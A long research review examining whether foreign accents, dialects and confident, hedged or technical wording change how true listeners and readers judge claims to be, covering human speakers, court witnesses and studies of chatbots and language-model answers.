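The new listeners also understood the Polish speakers very well. Those who had practised on the accent and those who had not both typed about 50 of the 60 words correctly. Barlow and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the effort explanation, since people who understand an accent easily have no difficulty to mistake for a sign that a claim is false. This is fair, but practice still lacks support as a remedy, because the one experiment in which it worked did not replicate, and the replication found no gap for practice to reduce.

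The reason the two groups of listeners differed so much is unclear. Grabka and Lev-Ari had recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and many of their participants worked in the public sector. The Prolific participants may have heard more accents in daily life, and most knew at least a little of another language. The original gap was more than nine times its standard error, so chance in who took part is not a plausible explanation. Something about the recruitment, instructions or procedure must have differed.

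Barlow and colleagues also asked whether listeners agreed with six statements about Polish migrants, based on stereotypes such as poor English or taking British jobs. People who agreed more strongly gave lower truth ratings to all speakers, including the British ones, but they did not mark the Polish speakers down any further. However, people may hide their prejudices in a questionnaire.

### Other listeners and other languages

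Most other attempts to find the effect in native listeners have failed. Souza and Markman also ran a test with real accents, in which 65 students in Texas rated trivia from one American, two Brazilian and two Korean women on a ten-point scale. The accents were obvious, but truth ratings did not reliably differ. Another 60 students listened to product reviews and estimated what each product should cost. This time the researchers confirmed that the foreign speakers were harder to understand, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale of difficulty against 1.05 for the native speakers. Good reviews raised the estimates a great deal, but accents had no detectable effect. A price estimate depends on whether the listener believes the review, though it is a less direct measure of belief than a truth rating.

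A much larger online experiment in Switzerland had 377 participants, 194 French-speaking and 183 Swiss-German-speaking, who rated 48 statements in their own language from speakers with French, Swiss-German, Italian and English accents. *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited* (Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl, 2017) reports that the accents made no significant difference to the ratings, even though the participants did have stereotypes. When they matched adjectives to language groups, both groups tended to give the words for "credible" to speakers of their own language. *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?* (Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax, 2021) tested familiar and unfamiliar accents in French, both native and foreign, and also found that native listeners did not rate foreign-accented claims as less true.

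Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl did find an effect, but among non-native listeners. In their study, 121 students of English in Prague and Łódź heard twelve speakers read slightly simplified versions of the original statements and rated them on a seven-point scale. The students knew that the speakers were only reading. Overall, they believed native speakers more than non-native ones. In a comparison of four groups of three speakers, they believed British speakers more than Czech speakers and the other non-native speakers, but their ratings of Americans and Czechs did not differ significantly.

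This result is hard to explain by the effort of understanding an accent alone, because Czech students should find a Czech accent particularly easy, yet they believed Czech speakers no more than the other foreigners. The students may have regarded British pronunciation as correct and so trusted trivia spoken that way. Or they may have found British speech easiest to understand because they had studied it most. The experiment didn't measure effort, so its results fit either explanation. The particular voices may also have mattered, since each group had only three speakers.

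Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž (2016) found a similar split between types of listener. Non-native listeners trusted native speakers' statements more, while native listeners showed no such preference. Among the foreign-accented recordings, those that were easier to understand tended to be more credible, which gives the effort explanation limited support. Truong and Weber criticise the design because each statement belonged to particular speakers, so some speakers may have seemed more credible because their statements were more plausible.

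### Repeating the claim

Lorenzoni and colleagues looked for the effect of effort less directly, using the illusory truth effect, which is the tendency to rate a statement as truer the second time one encounters it. Psychologists usually attribute this to fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process. If a foreign accent makes statements harder to process, repetition should raise their truth ratings less.

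Each of the 60 Italian participants heard either only native speakers or only foreign speakers. The researchers hoped this would discourage people from comparing the two groups and so make stereotypes less prominent. They recorded 20 native speakers and 20 foreigners from 16 countries, which made it hard to adapt to a particular accent and reduced the influence of any single voice. Participants first heard 40 statements and said whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they heard those 40 again, mixed with 40 new ones, and rated all 80 for truth from 1 to 6.

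Repetition raised the average truth rating from 3.58 to 4.17 for native speakers and from 3.50 to 4.15 for foreign speakers, so its effect was about the same for both accents. For new statements, the closest equivalent of the original experiment, the 0.08-point gap between accents was not statistically significant.

Another 109 people rated the voices on eleven traits. They gave the foreigners lower scores on eight, including honesty and competence, but none of these traits helped predict the truth ratings. As in the Swiss experiment, listeners from the same population thought less of foreign speakers but did not believe their claims any less.

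Lorenzoni and colleagues take their results as evidence against the effort explanation. But their listeners may not have been making much extra effort. By the end of the experiment, they rated the foreign speakers 5.07 out of 6 for intelligibility and the native speakers 5.30, a difference that was not significant. People who heard only foreign accents also had no native speech to compare them with, so they may not have noticed a small difficulty that was present in every sentence. The sample of 30 people per group was also small for detecting a gap of a few per cent.

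### Regional accents

A regional accent also shows that the speaker comes from somewhere else, but it is usually easier to understand than a foreign one and is not a sign of a poor grasp of the language. If social distance alone caused disbelief, listeners should also disbelieve native speakers of their own language who have an accent from another country.

Frances, Costa and Baus, in *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, compared ten local speakers in Barcelona with ten from Latin America, mostly from Argentina, Chile and Colombia. They chose accents without strong low-status associations. On a nine-point scale, 25 listeners rated true statements 5.14 on average in the local accent and 5.09 in the Latin American ones, and false statements 4.80 and 4.78. The Latin American accents therefore made listeners neither more sceptical nor noticeably worse at telling true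 claims from false ones. But these listeners could barely tell true from false in any accent, so they had little room to get worse.

In another experiment, 25 listeners first heard statements in both kinds of accent and later rated them in writing. Repetition raised truth ratings by 2.0 points for statements first heard in the local accent and by 1.6 points for the others. That difference was not significant, but by the researchers' own calculations, samples of this size had little chance of detecting a small effect.

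Status may matter more than distance. *From accent to content* (González-Martín, Berd-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the accents of Madrid and the Canary Islands, a Spanish region that has long been poorer and less influential than the capital. The possible explanations predict different results. If people simply favour their own group, each group should believe its own accent more. If the effort of understanding an accent matters, each group should still favour its own, but Canarians should do so less strongly because they constantly hear the Madrid accent on radio and television. If the Canarian accent has low prestige everywhere, both groups should believe the Madrid accent more.

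The participants, 79 from each region, heard 40 invented news items and rated how authentic each one seemed, from 0 to 5. Both groups rated the Madrid accent slightly higher, with averages of 3.12 versus 3.04. This fits the prestige explanation and resembles the Montreal finding that French speakers also rated English voices higher. But the evidence is very weak. The *p*-value was 0.046, and rose as high as 0.09 when the researchers changed how long a participant could have lived outside their home region. A Bayesian analysis found that the data fit no effect slightly better than an effect. Each accent also had only two speakers, so one pleasant voice from Madrid could have produced the whole difference.

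### Which explanations survive

The studies used different scales, so the table shows each gap as a percentage of the scale's full range. A positive number means listeners rated claims truer in the native accent or, for regional accents, in the local or Madrid accent.

| Experiment | Listeners | Speakers per accent | Gap in truth ratings (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, no warning | 28 | 3 | 4.6 (mild), 5.4 (heavy) |
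| Lev-Ari and Keysar, forewarned | 27 | 3 | −0.4 (mild), 4.1 (heavy) |
| Grabka and Lev-Ari | 220 | 6 British, 8 Polish | 22 (14 after practice) |
| Barlow and colleagues | 216 | same recordings | less than 2 |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues, new statements | 60 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Frances and colleagues, heard once | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| González-Martín and colleagues | 158 | 2 | 1.6 |

The 22-point gap is an outlier. The other results differ less than their reported conclusions suggest. Lorenzoni and colleagues reported no effect of accent and González-Martín and colleagues reported a significant one, but both found a gap of 0.08 on a five-point scale. The González-Martín study could detect a small difference more easily because it had more listeners and each heard both accents.

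The choice of scale does not explain the disagreement, since the same 100-point scale produced both the largest gap and one of the smallest. Sample size explains only part of it. Several of the experiments that found no effect were too small to detect a 5% effect reliably, but the Swiss experiment, which was the largest of all, also found no effect.

Souza and Markman suggested that the 2010 result was a false positive. That remains possible, especially because the 2010 study used so few voices. Lorenzoni and colleagues, whose experiment had the most speakers, found almost no gap.

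Open prejudice does not explain the overall findings well. Studies in Switzerland, Italy and England measured stereotypes directly and found that they did not lead to lower truth ratings for the accents concerned. Results from Spain and from the students in Prague and Łódź hint that prestige may still have a small influence.

The effort explanation could still hold in a narrower form, in which an accent lowers belief only while listeners are struggling to understand it. This would account for many of the failures, because listeners in Barcelona, Italy, Switzerland and the English replication generally understood the speakers well. It fits the original experiment less well, since mild accents there lowered ratings almost as much as heavy ones. It could also be used to explain away every failure after the fact, by saying that the accent must have been too easy to understand.

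Lenience is even harder to test. Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that listeners may make allowances for foreign speakers but also find them harder to follow, and that the two effects may cancel out. This could be true, but almost any result would fit it unless someone measures the two effects separately.

A more decisive experiment would measure how hard each voice is to understand before collecting truth ratings. It would use at least 20 speakers per accent, as Lorenzoni and colleagues did, and include some foreign-accented speakers who are easy to understand and some native speakers who are hard to understand. If effort matters, listeners should doubt the hard-to-understand speakers in both groups. Asking listeners to repeat each claim in their own words would be the simplest way to find out how much of the gap is only mishearing.

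## Chatbots that speak in dialect or slang

Unlike an accent, a dialect has its own grammar. Many people hear that grammar as a series of mistakes, although it follows rules just as standard grammar does. From a sentence such as "Ants don't never sleep", a listener may guess where the speaker grew up, their class or race, and then how much they know. The last guess is the riskiest, because people who know a lot about a subject speak all sorts of dialects.

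### A witness in Florida

In 2013 a Florida jury acquitted George Zimmerman of murdering Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. The leading prosecution witness was Rachel Jeantel, a 19-year-old friend of Martin's who had been on the phone with him shortly before he died. She spoke African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. According to Rickford and King's *Justice for Jeantels* (2013), she testified for nearly six hours, longer than any other witness.

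Juror B37, one of the six jurors, later told a television interviewer that she had not found Jeantel credible. She also said that Jeantel was often hard to understand because she "was using phrases I had never heard before". The linguist John Rickford reported these remarks in Truthout's *Race, Credibility, Communication and Evidence in the Zimmerman Trial, and Beyond*.

In *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), Rickford and King showed that Jeantel's grammar was highly systematic. They considered two reasons why jurors might have dismissed her (summarised in Linguistics Research Digest, 2020). The jury, which was mostly white and suburban and had no Black members, may have been unfamiliar with her dialect, and courts do not provide dialect interpreters. Jurors may also have been biased, which can itself make speech harder to understand. In studies that Rickford and King cite, white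 listeners understood less when they believed that the speaker was Black. A juror who says she couldn't follow a witness may therefore have been hindered by unfamiliarity, bias or both.

It is impossible to tell from a single trial how much Jeantel's dialect mattered. The defence also accused her of changing her story since earlier interviews, which would be a reason to doubt any witness, whatever their dialect. King and Rickford (2023) say it is difficult to point to any single factor behind the jury's decision.

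A dialect can also make a speaker more believable. Before the verdict, Rickford suggested in Language Log's *Rachel Jeantel's language in the Zimmerman trial* that such vernacular testimony might count as a sign of truthfulness. He quoted an old observation that ordinary Haitians associate Creole with truth and French with bluff. He also expected the jury to understand Jeantel, but after hearing from Juror B37 he conceded in Language Log's *Understanding across varieties of English* (2013) that he had been partly wrong.

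### A speaker with no community

Unlike Jeantel, who spoke the way she did because of where and with whom she grew up, a chatbot speaks a dialect because someone instructed or trained it to. Its dialect is a reason to doubt its answer only if that instruction or training also changed the content of what it says.

Users can still draw conclusions about the company from the chatbot's dialect, such as which customers the company has in mind and whether it takes them seriously. A Black user might find a chatbot that speaks African American English welcoming, or might suspect that a mostly white company is imitating how she talks.

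### Relying on an answer before seeing it

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) expected people to rely more on a chatbot that used their own dialect or slang. They recruited 498 Black Americans who said they often used African American English, and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who said they often used Queer slang. Queer slang borrows much from drag culture and African American English, but it is closer to standard English than African American English is.

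Each participant watched clips from two videos that psychologists use to show how much viewers miss. After each clip, participants got ten questions that other people had rated as difficult, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. A different chatbot offered help with each clip, one in standard English and the other in the participant's dialect or slang. The researchers varied which came first.

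The chatbots' suggestions were prewritten, and participants saw only the opening words. One suggestion began "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's..." in standard English and "I'm wit it, think it's..." in African American English. Participants could accept the hidden answer or work it out themselves. The researchers told participants they would earn points for accepting a correct answer and receive a penalty for accepting a wrong one, but never calculated scores.

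The study hid the chatbot's answers so that participants could not judge whether they were plausible. Reliance therefore meant betting on an unseen answer, and nobody rated a claim as true or false. The trust score came from four statements about whether the chatbot was honest, trustworthy, dependable and reliable.

The main analysis included only the 399 people in the first group and 406 in the second who said that one chatbot "definitely" used the dialect or slang and that the other did "not at all". In the table, *d* is the size of a difference divided by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Social presence is how warm, sociable and personal the chatbot seemed.

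| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions in standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Accepted suggestions in dialect or slang | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Difference in reliance | *d* = 0.12, *p* = 0.03 | *d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.09 |
| Trust | higher for standard (*d* = 0.19) | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | higher for standard (*d* = 0.20) | no significant difference |
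| Frustration | lower for standard (*d* = 0.22) | lower for standard (*d* = 0.25) |
| Social presence | no significant difference | higher for slang (*d* = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard chatbot | 70% | about 50% |

The African American English speakers clearly preferred the standard chatbot but relied on it only slightly more, accepting on average about a third of a suggestion more out of ten. Trust was also only weakly correlated with reliance, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.39 across the two groups and their chatbots.

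According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on standard English, but the difference was not statistically significant for Queer slang speakers. The gaps were 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and a one-point difference could easily be chance, so this does not show that the groups behaved differently. The contrast in preference, 70% against 50%, is much stronger evidence that they differ.

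Dropping the people who failed the check may have affected these results. Some of them probably didn't notice the dialect, so the figures apply to cases where the dialect is obvious. Others may have noticed it but found it so unconvincing that they answered "sometimes" instead of "definitely", and leaving them out could understate the damage a bad imitation does.

The translations into African American English also changed how confident the chatbot sounded, because OpenAI's GPT-4 translated the whole phrase, including the expression of confidence. "I believe it's" became "think it's", and "I would answer it's" became "I'd say it's". For Queer slang, the researchers changed only the words before the expression of confidence, so "Hi friend, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's".

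Basoah and colleagues list how often people in an earlier experiment relied on standard English answers with such openings. The rate was 64% for "I believe it's" but 44% for "I think it's", and 68% for "I would answer it's" but 52% for "I would say it's". If those differences carried over, these two translations would lower average reliance over ten questions by (20 + 16)/10 = 3.6 points, about the whole gap. They may not carry over to a different task, but the small drop in reliance could be due to weaker expressions of confidence and have little to do with dialect.

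### How much dialect, and in whose voice

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) varied how much African American English a chatbot used. They took 100 existing conversations in which one speaker had a role such as teacher, doctor or receptionist. Three language models rewrote that speaker's lines with a low, medium or high density of dialect features. The researchers prompted the models to write in the voice of a middle-aged woman and keep the content the same. They also used a rewriting prompt for the standard English version.

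Twelve university students who grew up with African American English and still used it regularly rated the written conversations on five-point scales. One of the statements they rated was "I find this chatbot to be trustworthy", which again measures trust in the speaker rather than belief in any claim.

For the spoken version, the researchers used text-to-speech software to imitate the voice of a Black woman from a collection of recorded interviews. The synthetic voice read the standard wording and the rewrites by Claude, the model whose dialect had worked best. Eight students compared these recordings with standard wording read in a Standard American voice. The paper plots the average ratings but doesn't list them, so the table gives only their direction.

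| Density of dialect features | Text, compared with standard text | African American voice, compared with standard wording in a Standard American voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | (the baseline) | better overall, including on comfort, suitability for the role and preference |
| Low | lower, though trustworthiness was generally above the midpoint | higher on warmth, similarity to the rater and preference |
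| Medium | lower, with little added offence | higher on warmth and similarity to the rater |
| High | lowest, with many scores near neutral or below | lower on most measures |

In writing, standard English had the best average on every measure, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. In speech, an African American voice with standard wording was the most successful combination.

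The advantage of that voice is less certain than the harm done by a high density of dialect. Each accent came from a single short clip of one speaker, so the students may have liked one woman's voice rather than her accent. Verbal-guise tests with one speaker per accent have the same problem. The four densities all used the same African American voice, so differences between them must come from the wording or from how well the software pronounced it. With only eight or twelve raters, a couple of people with strong views could also have moved the averages.

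The rewrites changed more than the dialect. In one original conversation, a motel receptionist says "Let me check" before asking for a guest's name. In the rewrite, the receptionist calls the guest "baby girl" and offers to go through the bookings "one mo' time". A guest could find that presumptuous in any dialect. The high-density rewrites also preserved the original meaning less well, so the students may have had good reason to trust them less.

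### Register and credibility

Some of these results may come from a mismatch between the language and the job. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Chatbots language design*, studied such mismatches in standard English before language models made rewriting easy. They paid three experienced tourist advisers in Flagstaff, Arizona, to answer questions online, then rewrote the answers, partly by hand, to match the register of conversations written for people learning English. For example, they added contractions and used "I" and "you" more often.

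The researchers showed 178 people a question with both answers, told them a chatbot would be giving the answers, and asked which was more credible. They defined credibility as confidence that the information was accurate, which is closer to a truth rating than any measure in the two dialect studies. Overall, participants preferred the original answers for credibility, appropriateness and user experience.

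But a forced choice shows only which answer people favour, not by how much. Someone who thinks one answer is 91% likely to be accurate and the other 90% will choose the first, and so will someone who thinks the second is nonsense. The answers also differed slightly in content. A separate group of 88 people rated the similarity of the answers' information at 87 out of 100 on average. One original answer mentioned discount coupons "inside the visitor center behind the desk", and the rewrite left out the desk. A more specific answer can reasonably seem more credible, because it suggests that the adviser has been there.

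The study gives less evidence about which words made an answer credible. A statistical model based on the answers' grammar predicted people's choices only slightly better than always guessing that they would choose the original. Participants tended to choose answers with fewer nouns and more clauses joined by words like "and". Chaves and colleagues also conclude that contractions reduced credibility, but the formula they give for their model seems to imply the opposite. They entered each feature as the original count minus the rewritten count, so a negative coefficient favours the rewrite when it has more contractions.

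### From trust to truth ratings

None of these three studies had participants rate the truth of identical claims. The two dialect studies provide evidence about reliance and trust, but they don't show whether dialect changes what people believe.

To test whether a chatbot's dialect affects how true its claims seem, a researcher could show people complete claims, half of them true, and ask how likely each is to be true. Fluent speakers of the dialect would write the dialect versions and check that the claims, including any hedges, stayed the same.

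The participants should also include people who don't speak the dialect. Basoah and colleagues and Finch and colleagues chose users of the dialect because they were testing personalisation, but the juror who doubted Jeantel didn't speak it. Results from the United States may not hold for dialects elsewhere, some of which carry much less stigma or even have local prestige. Results may also differ for robots, because a body gives people more reason to imagine a speaker with a background. Finch and colleagues mention research in which a virtual robot that mixed features of two languages made a poor impression on the people it was meant to resemble.

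### Why dialect speakers might prefer standard English

Difficulty in understanding the dialect, an obvious explanation after the Jeantel case, fits these participants badly. Basoah and colleagues admitted only people who were confident they understood the dialect, and Finch and colleagues' students had grown up with it. Reading it could still take them some effort, because people see African American English in print less often than they hear it, and spellings such as "dem" and "wit" slow a reader down. That would help explain why dialect did worse in text than in speech, and why the highest density, which had by far the most respelling, did worst.

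Participants' comments are ambiguous evidence for this explanation. Basoah and colleagues applied the label "comprehensible" to 78 of the African American English group's comments about the standard chatbot, but to only 13 of their comments about the dialect one. The label also covered comments that a chatbot seemed educated or confident, so some of the 78 may have come from people who understood both chatbots perfectly well and thought the standard one sounded cleverer.

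Basoah and colleagues mainly blame inauthenticity, meaning that the model did not use the dialect naturally or respectfully. One participant said that the dialect chatbot sounded "like a joke". Another disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. The students in Finch and colleagues' study noticed that most of the models sounded like young men, although the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman.

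The checks on the phrases would not have caught this. Basoah and colleagues kept a phrase if at least four of five raters, who could be from any background, associated it with African American English. A caricature would pass that test easily because it is meant to be recognisable. It would have been more useful to ask speakers of the dialect whether anyone they know would say "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" when asked about a card trick.

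Still, inauthenticity doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the Queer slang speakers complained more often and yet their trust did not fall. They made 60 comments about exaggerated or disrespectful slang, while the other group made 24 about unnatural or disrespectful dialect. They also made far more comments about enjoying the slang (156 against 21), which may have offset the complaints. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" The comparison is rough because the researchers used different labels for the two groups.

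People may also expect a chatbot to use standard English because nearly every chatbot they have used does. One participant said the standard version sounded "like an actual AI". Chaves and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot can lose credibility by using the wrong register for its role, even if it doesn't use a stigmatised dialect. But comments about formality were about equally common in both of Basoah and colleagues' groups (12% each), so this explanation also doesn't easily account for the difference in trust. If expectation is the main cause, the preference should weaken as people get used to a dialect chatbot, as Finch and colleagues suggest it might. But their study and Basoah and colleagues' both measured first impressions.

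Dialect speakers may trust a chatbot that uses their dialect less because they have learned to look down on the dialect themselves. One participant thought that the standard chatbot sounded intelligent and that the other didn't "know how to speak proper English". French-speaking Montrealers once similarly rated French voices lower than English ones. Basoah and colleagues counted only eight comments about improper English, but the same attitude may also have led participants to praise the standard chatbot as "professional" or "reliable". It could also explain why trust fell for African American English and not for Queer slang, since schools have long treated African American English as bad grammar, while people choose to use slang.

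If the students in Finch and colleagues' study had such a prejudice, it was probably against the grammar rather than against sounding Black, because they liked the African American voice when it used standard wording. Inauthenticity could also explain that result, since the voice imitated a real woman, while the dialect was a language model's guess at how such a woman might write. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could show all participants the same well-written messages in dialect, telling half that a Black person wrote them and the rest that a chatbot did. Prejudice against the grammar should lower trust in both the person and the chatbot, while discomfort with a machine imitating the dialect should lower trust only in the chatbot.

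## Confident, complex or friendly wording and the errors people miss

Two speakers of the same dialect can differ in how sure they sound. Confidence can be evidence of knowledge, so listeners have reason to consider it, but those who rely on it too much will miss confident speakers' mistakes.

### Powerful and powerless witnesses

The best-known experiments on sounding sure come from a group at Duke University in North Carolina that included Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr. In the summer of 1974 they recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, more than 150 hours of speech. Conley, O'Barr and Lind, in *The Power of Language* (1978), describe a recurring manner of speaking with many hedges ("I think", "kinda"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms such as "sir", rising intonation and intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely". The group called this style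 "powerless" because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most, and women used it more than men. Expert witnesses and well-educated professional men tended to speak without these features, in what the group called the "powerful" style. Asked how long an ambulance took to arrive, a powerful witness says "Twenty minutes", while a powerless one says "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes".

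To find out how jurors react, the group ran what was in effect a matched-guise test. A male and a female actor each played the witness in two recorded versions of real testimony, one in the original powerless style and one with most of the powerless features removed. The lawsuit was over a patient who had died after a car and an ambulance collided, and the witness was a friend who had been riding with the patient. Each of 96 students heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

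| | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 2 | 22 | 2 | 21 |
| Hesitations | 13 | 73 | 18 | 51 |
| Intensifiers | 0 | 35 | 0 | 31 |
| Length of tape (minutes) | 7:31 | 9:30 | 7:43 | 9:39 |
| Rating: was telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Rating: was competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |

The powerless style lowered belief in the witness by 18% of the rating scale for the woman and 14% for the man. These drops are about three times the gap Lev-Ari and Keysar found for foreign accents. The two measures differ slightly, because these students rated whether the witness was telling the truth, and an honest witness can still be wrong about what happened.

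As with "Ants probably don't sleep", the hedges made the claims more likely to be true. But the students presumably treated the hedges as information about the witness.

The experiment can't show which feature caused the effect, because all of them changed together and the powerless tapes were also two minutes longer. In *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*, Hosman and Wright (1987) tested two of the features in a simulated trial. Listeners found speakers with few hedges and few hesitations the most authoritative, and both features affected listeners' judgements of guilt. In *"Powerful/Powerless" language in court*, Thompson (2002) questions both the Duke group's design and its claims about powerless speech.

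Most people communicate with chatbots in writing, which lacks spoken hesitations such as "uh", but the effect of powerful wording doesn't seem to depend on a voice. *Language power and persuasion* reports an experiment in which powerful wording made people like a hypothetical electronic gadget more than powerless wording did, both in print and on video. The experiment measured attitudes, and people can like a gadget without believing every claim about it.

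The Duke group also repeated the experiment with three sets of jury instructions: standard ones, a version with a general warning that ways of speaking can reflect a person's background, and a version with a more specific warning that also described features such as "I think that" and rising intonation. Averaged over the two witnesses, the gap in belief between the styles was 1.6 points with the standard instructions, 1.3 with the general warning and 2.1 with the specific one. Conley and colleagues found no significant reduction and doubted that a judge's instructions could solve the problem.

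But these warnings were weak, because neither included an instruction to disregard style. The specific one left the matter to jurors and listed three reasons a witness might talk this way: natural caution, not knowing what happened, or deliberate evasiveness. It would therefore have introduced the idea of evasiveness to any juror who hadn't already thought of it.

### Assertive answers and the errors in them

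Hosking and colleagues studied this question in evaluations of language model output, and they knew of no earlier work that had done so. They asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. Some prompts had no style instruction. Each of the others told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use short words as if talking to a child, or to use long words and technical terms like an expert. The readers never saw these instructions.

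This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) marked errors in them, with instructions to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. Two other groups rated the answers' quality and their style. The researchers then labelled 300 of the answers themselves, more carefully. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

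| Style instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the plain ones, and fewer in the assertive answers. The researchers found the opposite. A developer with only the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that the assertive instruction made the models most accurate and the cautious one made them least accurate. By the researchers' labels, the cautious answers were the most accurate and the assertive ones were nearly the least accurate.

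The experiment gives decent evidence that people miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but it doesn't establish that they miss more in assertive answers than in a chatbot's ordinary, plain style. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive style, 12 out of 59 in the plain style and 6 out of 48 in the cautious style. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, the difference between the assertive and cautious gaps (22.3 against 5.4) is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between the assertive and plain gaps is less than one standard error.

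The researchers also knew what they were testing and could easily recognise an assertive answer. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If assertiveness swayed them too, they would have missed some errors in the assertive answers, and the true gap would be wider. If they searched those answers harder because they expected hidden errors, the true gap would be narrower.

The crowdworkers probably missed so many errors, even in plain answers, partly because they had little time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Hardly anyone could have looked up every fact. The researchers also used the most common label for each answer, which hides some of the errors individuals noticed. If each of four workers independently notices an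 error 30% of the time, the combined label will include it only about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half.

Lack of time only partly explains why workers would fall back on tone, because the same pattern appeared for inconsistencies, which can be spotted without looking anything up. These are errors where an answer misrepresents something in the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article. In assertive answers, the crowdworkers reported inconsistencies at a rate of 2.6% and the researchers at 19.3%. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers' rate was 8.5% and the researchers' was 14.6%.

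An earlier part of the study suggests how tone might affect judgements of fact. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked them as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form a good or bad impression of an answer, then see errors where that impression leads them to expect some. An assertive tone could create a good impression, just as irrelevance creates a bad one. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were closely correlated (0.68), though this could also mean that good answers sound assertive.

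The models in this experiment are long out of date, but its main finding is about readers. The errors may now be harder to find. A reader who could spot a bad recipe for sloe gin in 2023 may be much less likely to catch a stronger model's subtler mistakes, and would then have even less to go on besides tone.

### Why complex wording worked differently

Hosking and colleagues found that technical language did not hide errors, though they had expected it would too, because readers might take it as a sign of an intelligent and knowledgeable author. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate whether the wording was simple, plain or complex (5.1%, 4.3% and 4.4%). The researchers themselves counted fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones, so the gap between their count and the crowdworkers' was smaller for complex answers.

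One possible reason is that the instructions changed the factual content of the answers. A model that must explain something "as if you were talking to a child" has to leave out qualifications that a model writing as an expert can keep, and a statement without its qualifications is often false. If that happened here, the simple answers contained more errors and the crowdworkers didn't notice. The evidence for this difference is thin, since 25.0% and 18.6% correspond to about 15 and 11 wrong answers.

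Complex wording may also make a claim more believable by suggesting expertise, but less believable by being harder to read, as research on processing fluency would predict. The two effects could roughly cancel out, though this is a guess because the study didn't measure reading effort.

The Duke group found a case where trying to sound more educated made a witness less convincing. An assistant ambulance attendant with little medical training had tried to impress the court by calling three days "seventy-two hours" and describing a woman who had been knocked out as "comatose". When actors recreated this sort of testimony, students rated the witness 2.05 for how convincing he was, compared with 3.19 when he used ordinary formal language. They rated his competence −0.09, compared with 2.19 for the formal version. Conley and colleagues think that jurors punish people who speak above their social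 station. An explanation kinder to jurors is that misusing a medical word is good evidence of not knowing much medicine. Either way, the finding has limited relevance to chatbots, because a language model told to sound like an expert rarely misuses long words.

In the chatbot experiment, complex wording did hide one kind of error, repetition. The researchers found it in 15.2% of complex answers, while the crowdworkers found it in 3.2%. Perhaps it is harder to notice that two long sentences make the same point.

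### Confident reasoning about right and wrong

Hosking and colleagues let each model write its own assertive answers, so tone and content changed together. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed only a few words between versions. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Its wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The versions differed in length by only about a word or two on average.

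Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The researchers estimated that the odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one (log-odds coefficient −0.49; *e*^−0.49 ≈ 0.61). For example, if half of the readers of a neutral version reported an error, about 38% of the readers of the confident version would. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

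Confident wording may suppress scrutiny, as Park and colleagues conclude, but the percentages in the table don't measure how many errors people missed. Participants reported an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of 58%. All three figures in the table are well below 58%, which makes sense only if they also include the sound explanations, where 15.5% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. Confident wording could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. In signal detection terms, it may have shifted the criterion, making people less willing to report an error, without making them any worse at telling good reasoning from bad. People probably did overlook some real flaws, though, because a breakdown by type of flaw shows the largest drop for missing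 steps.

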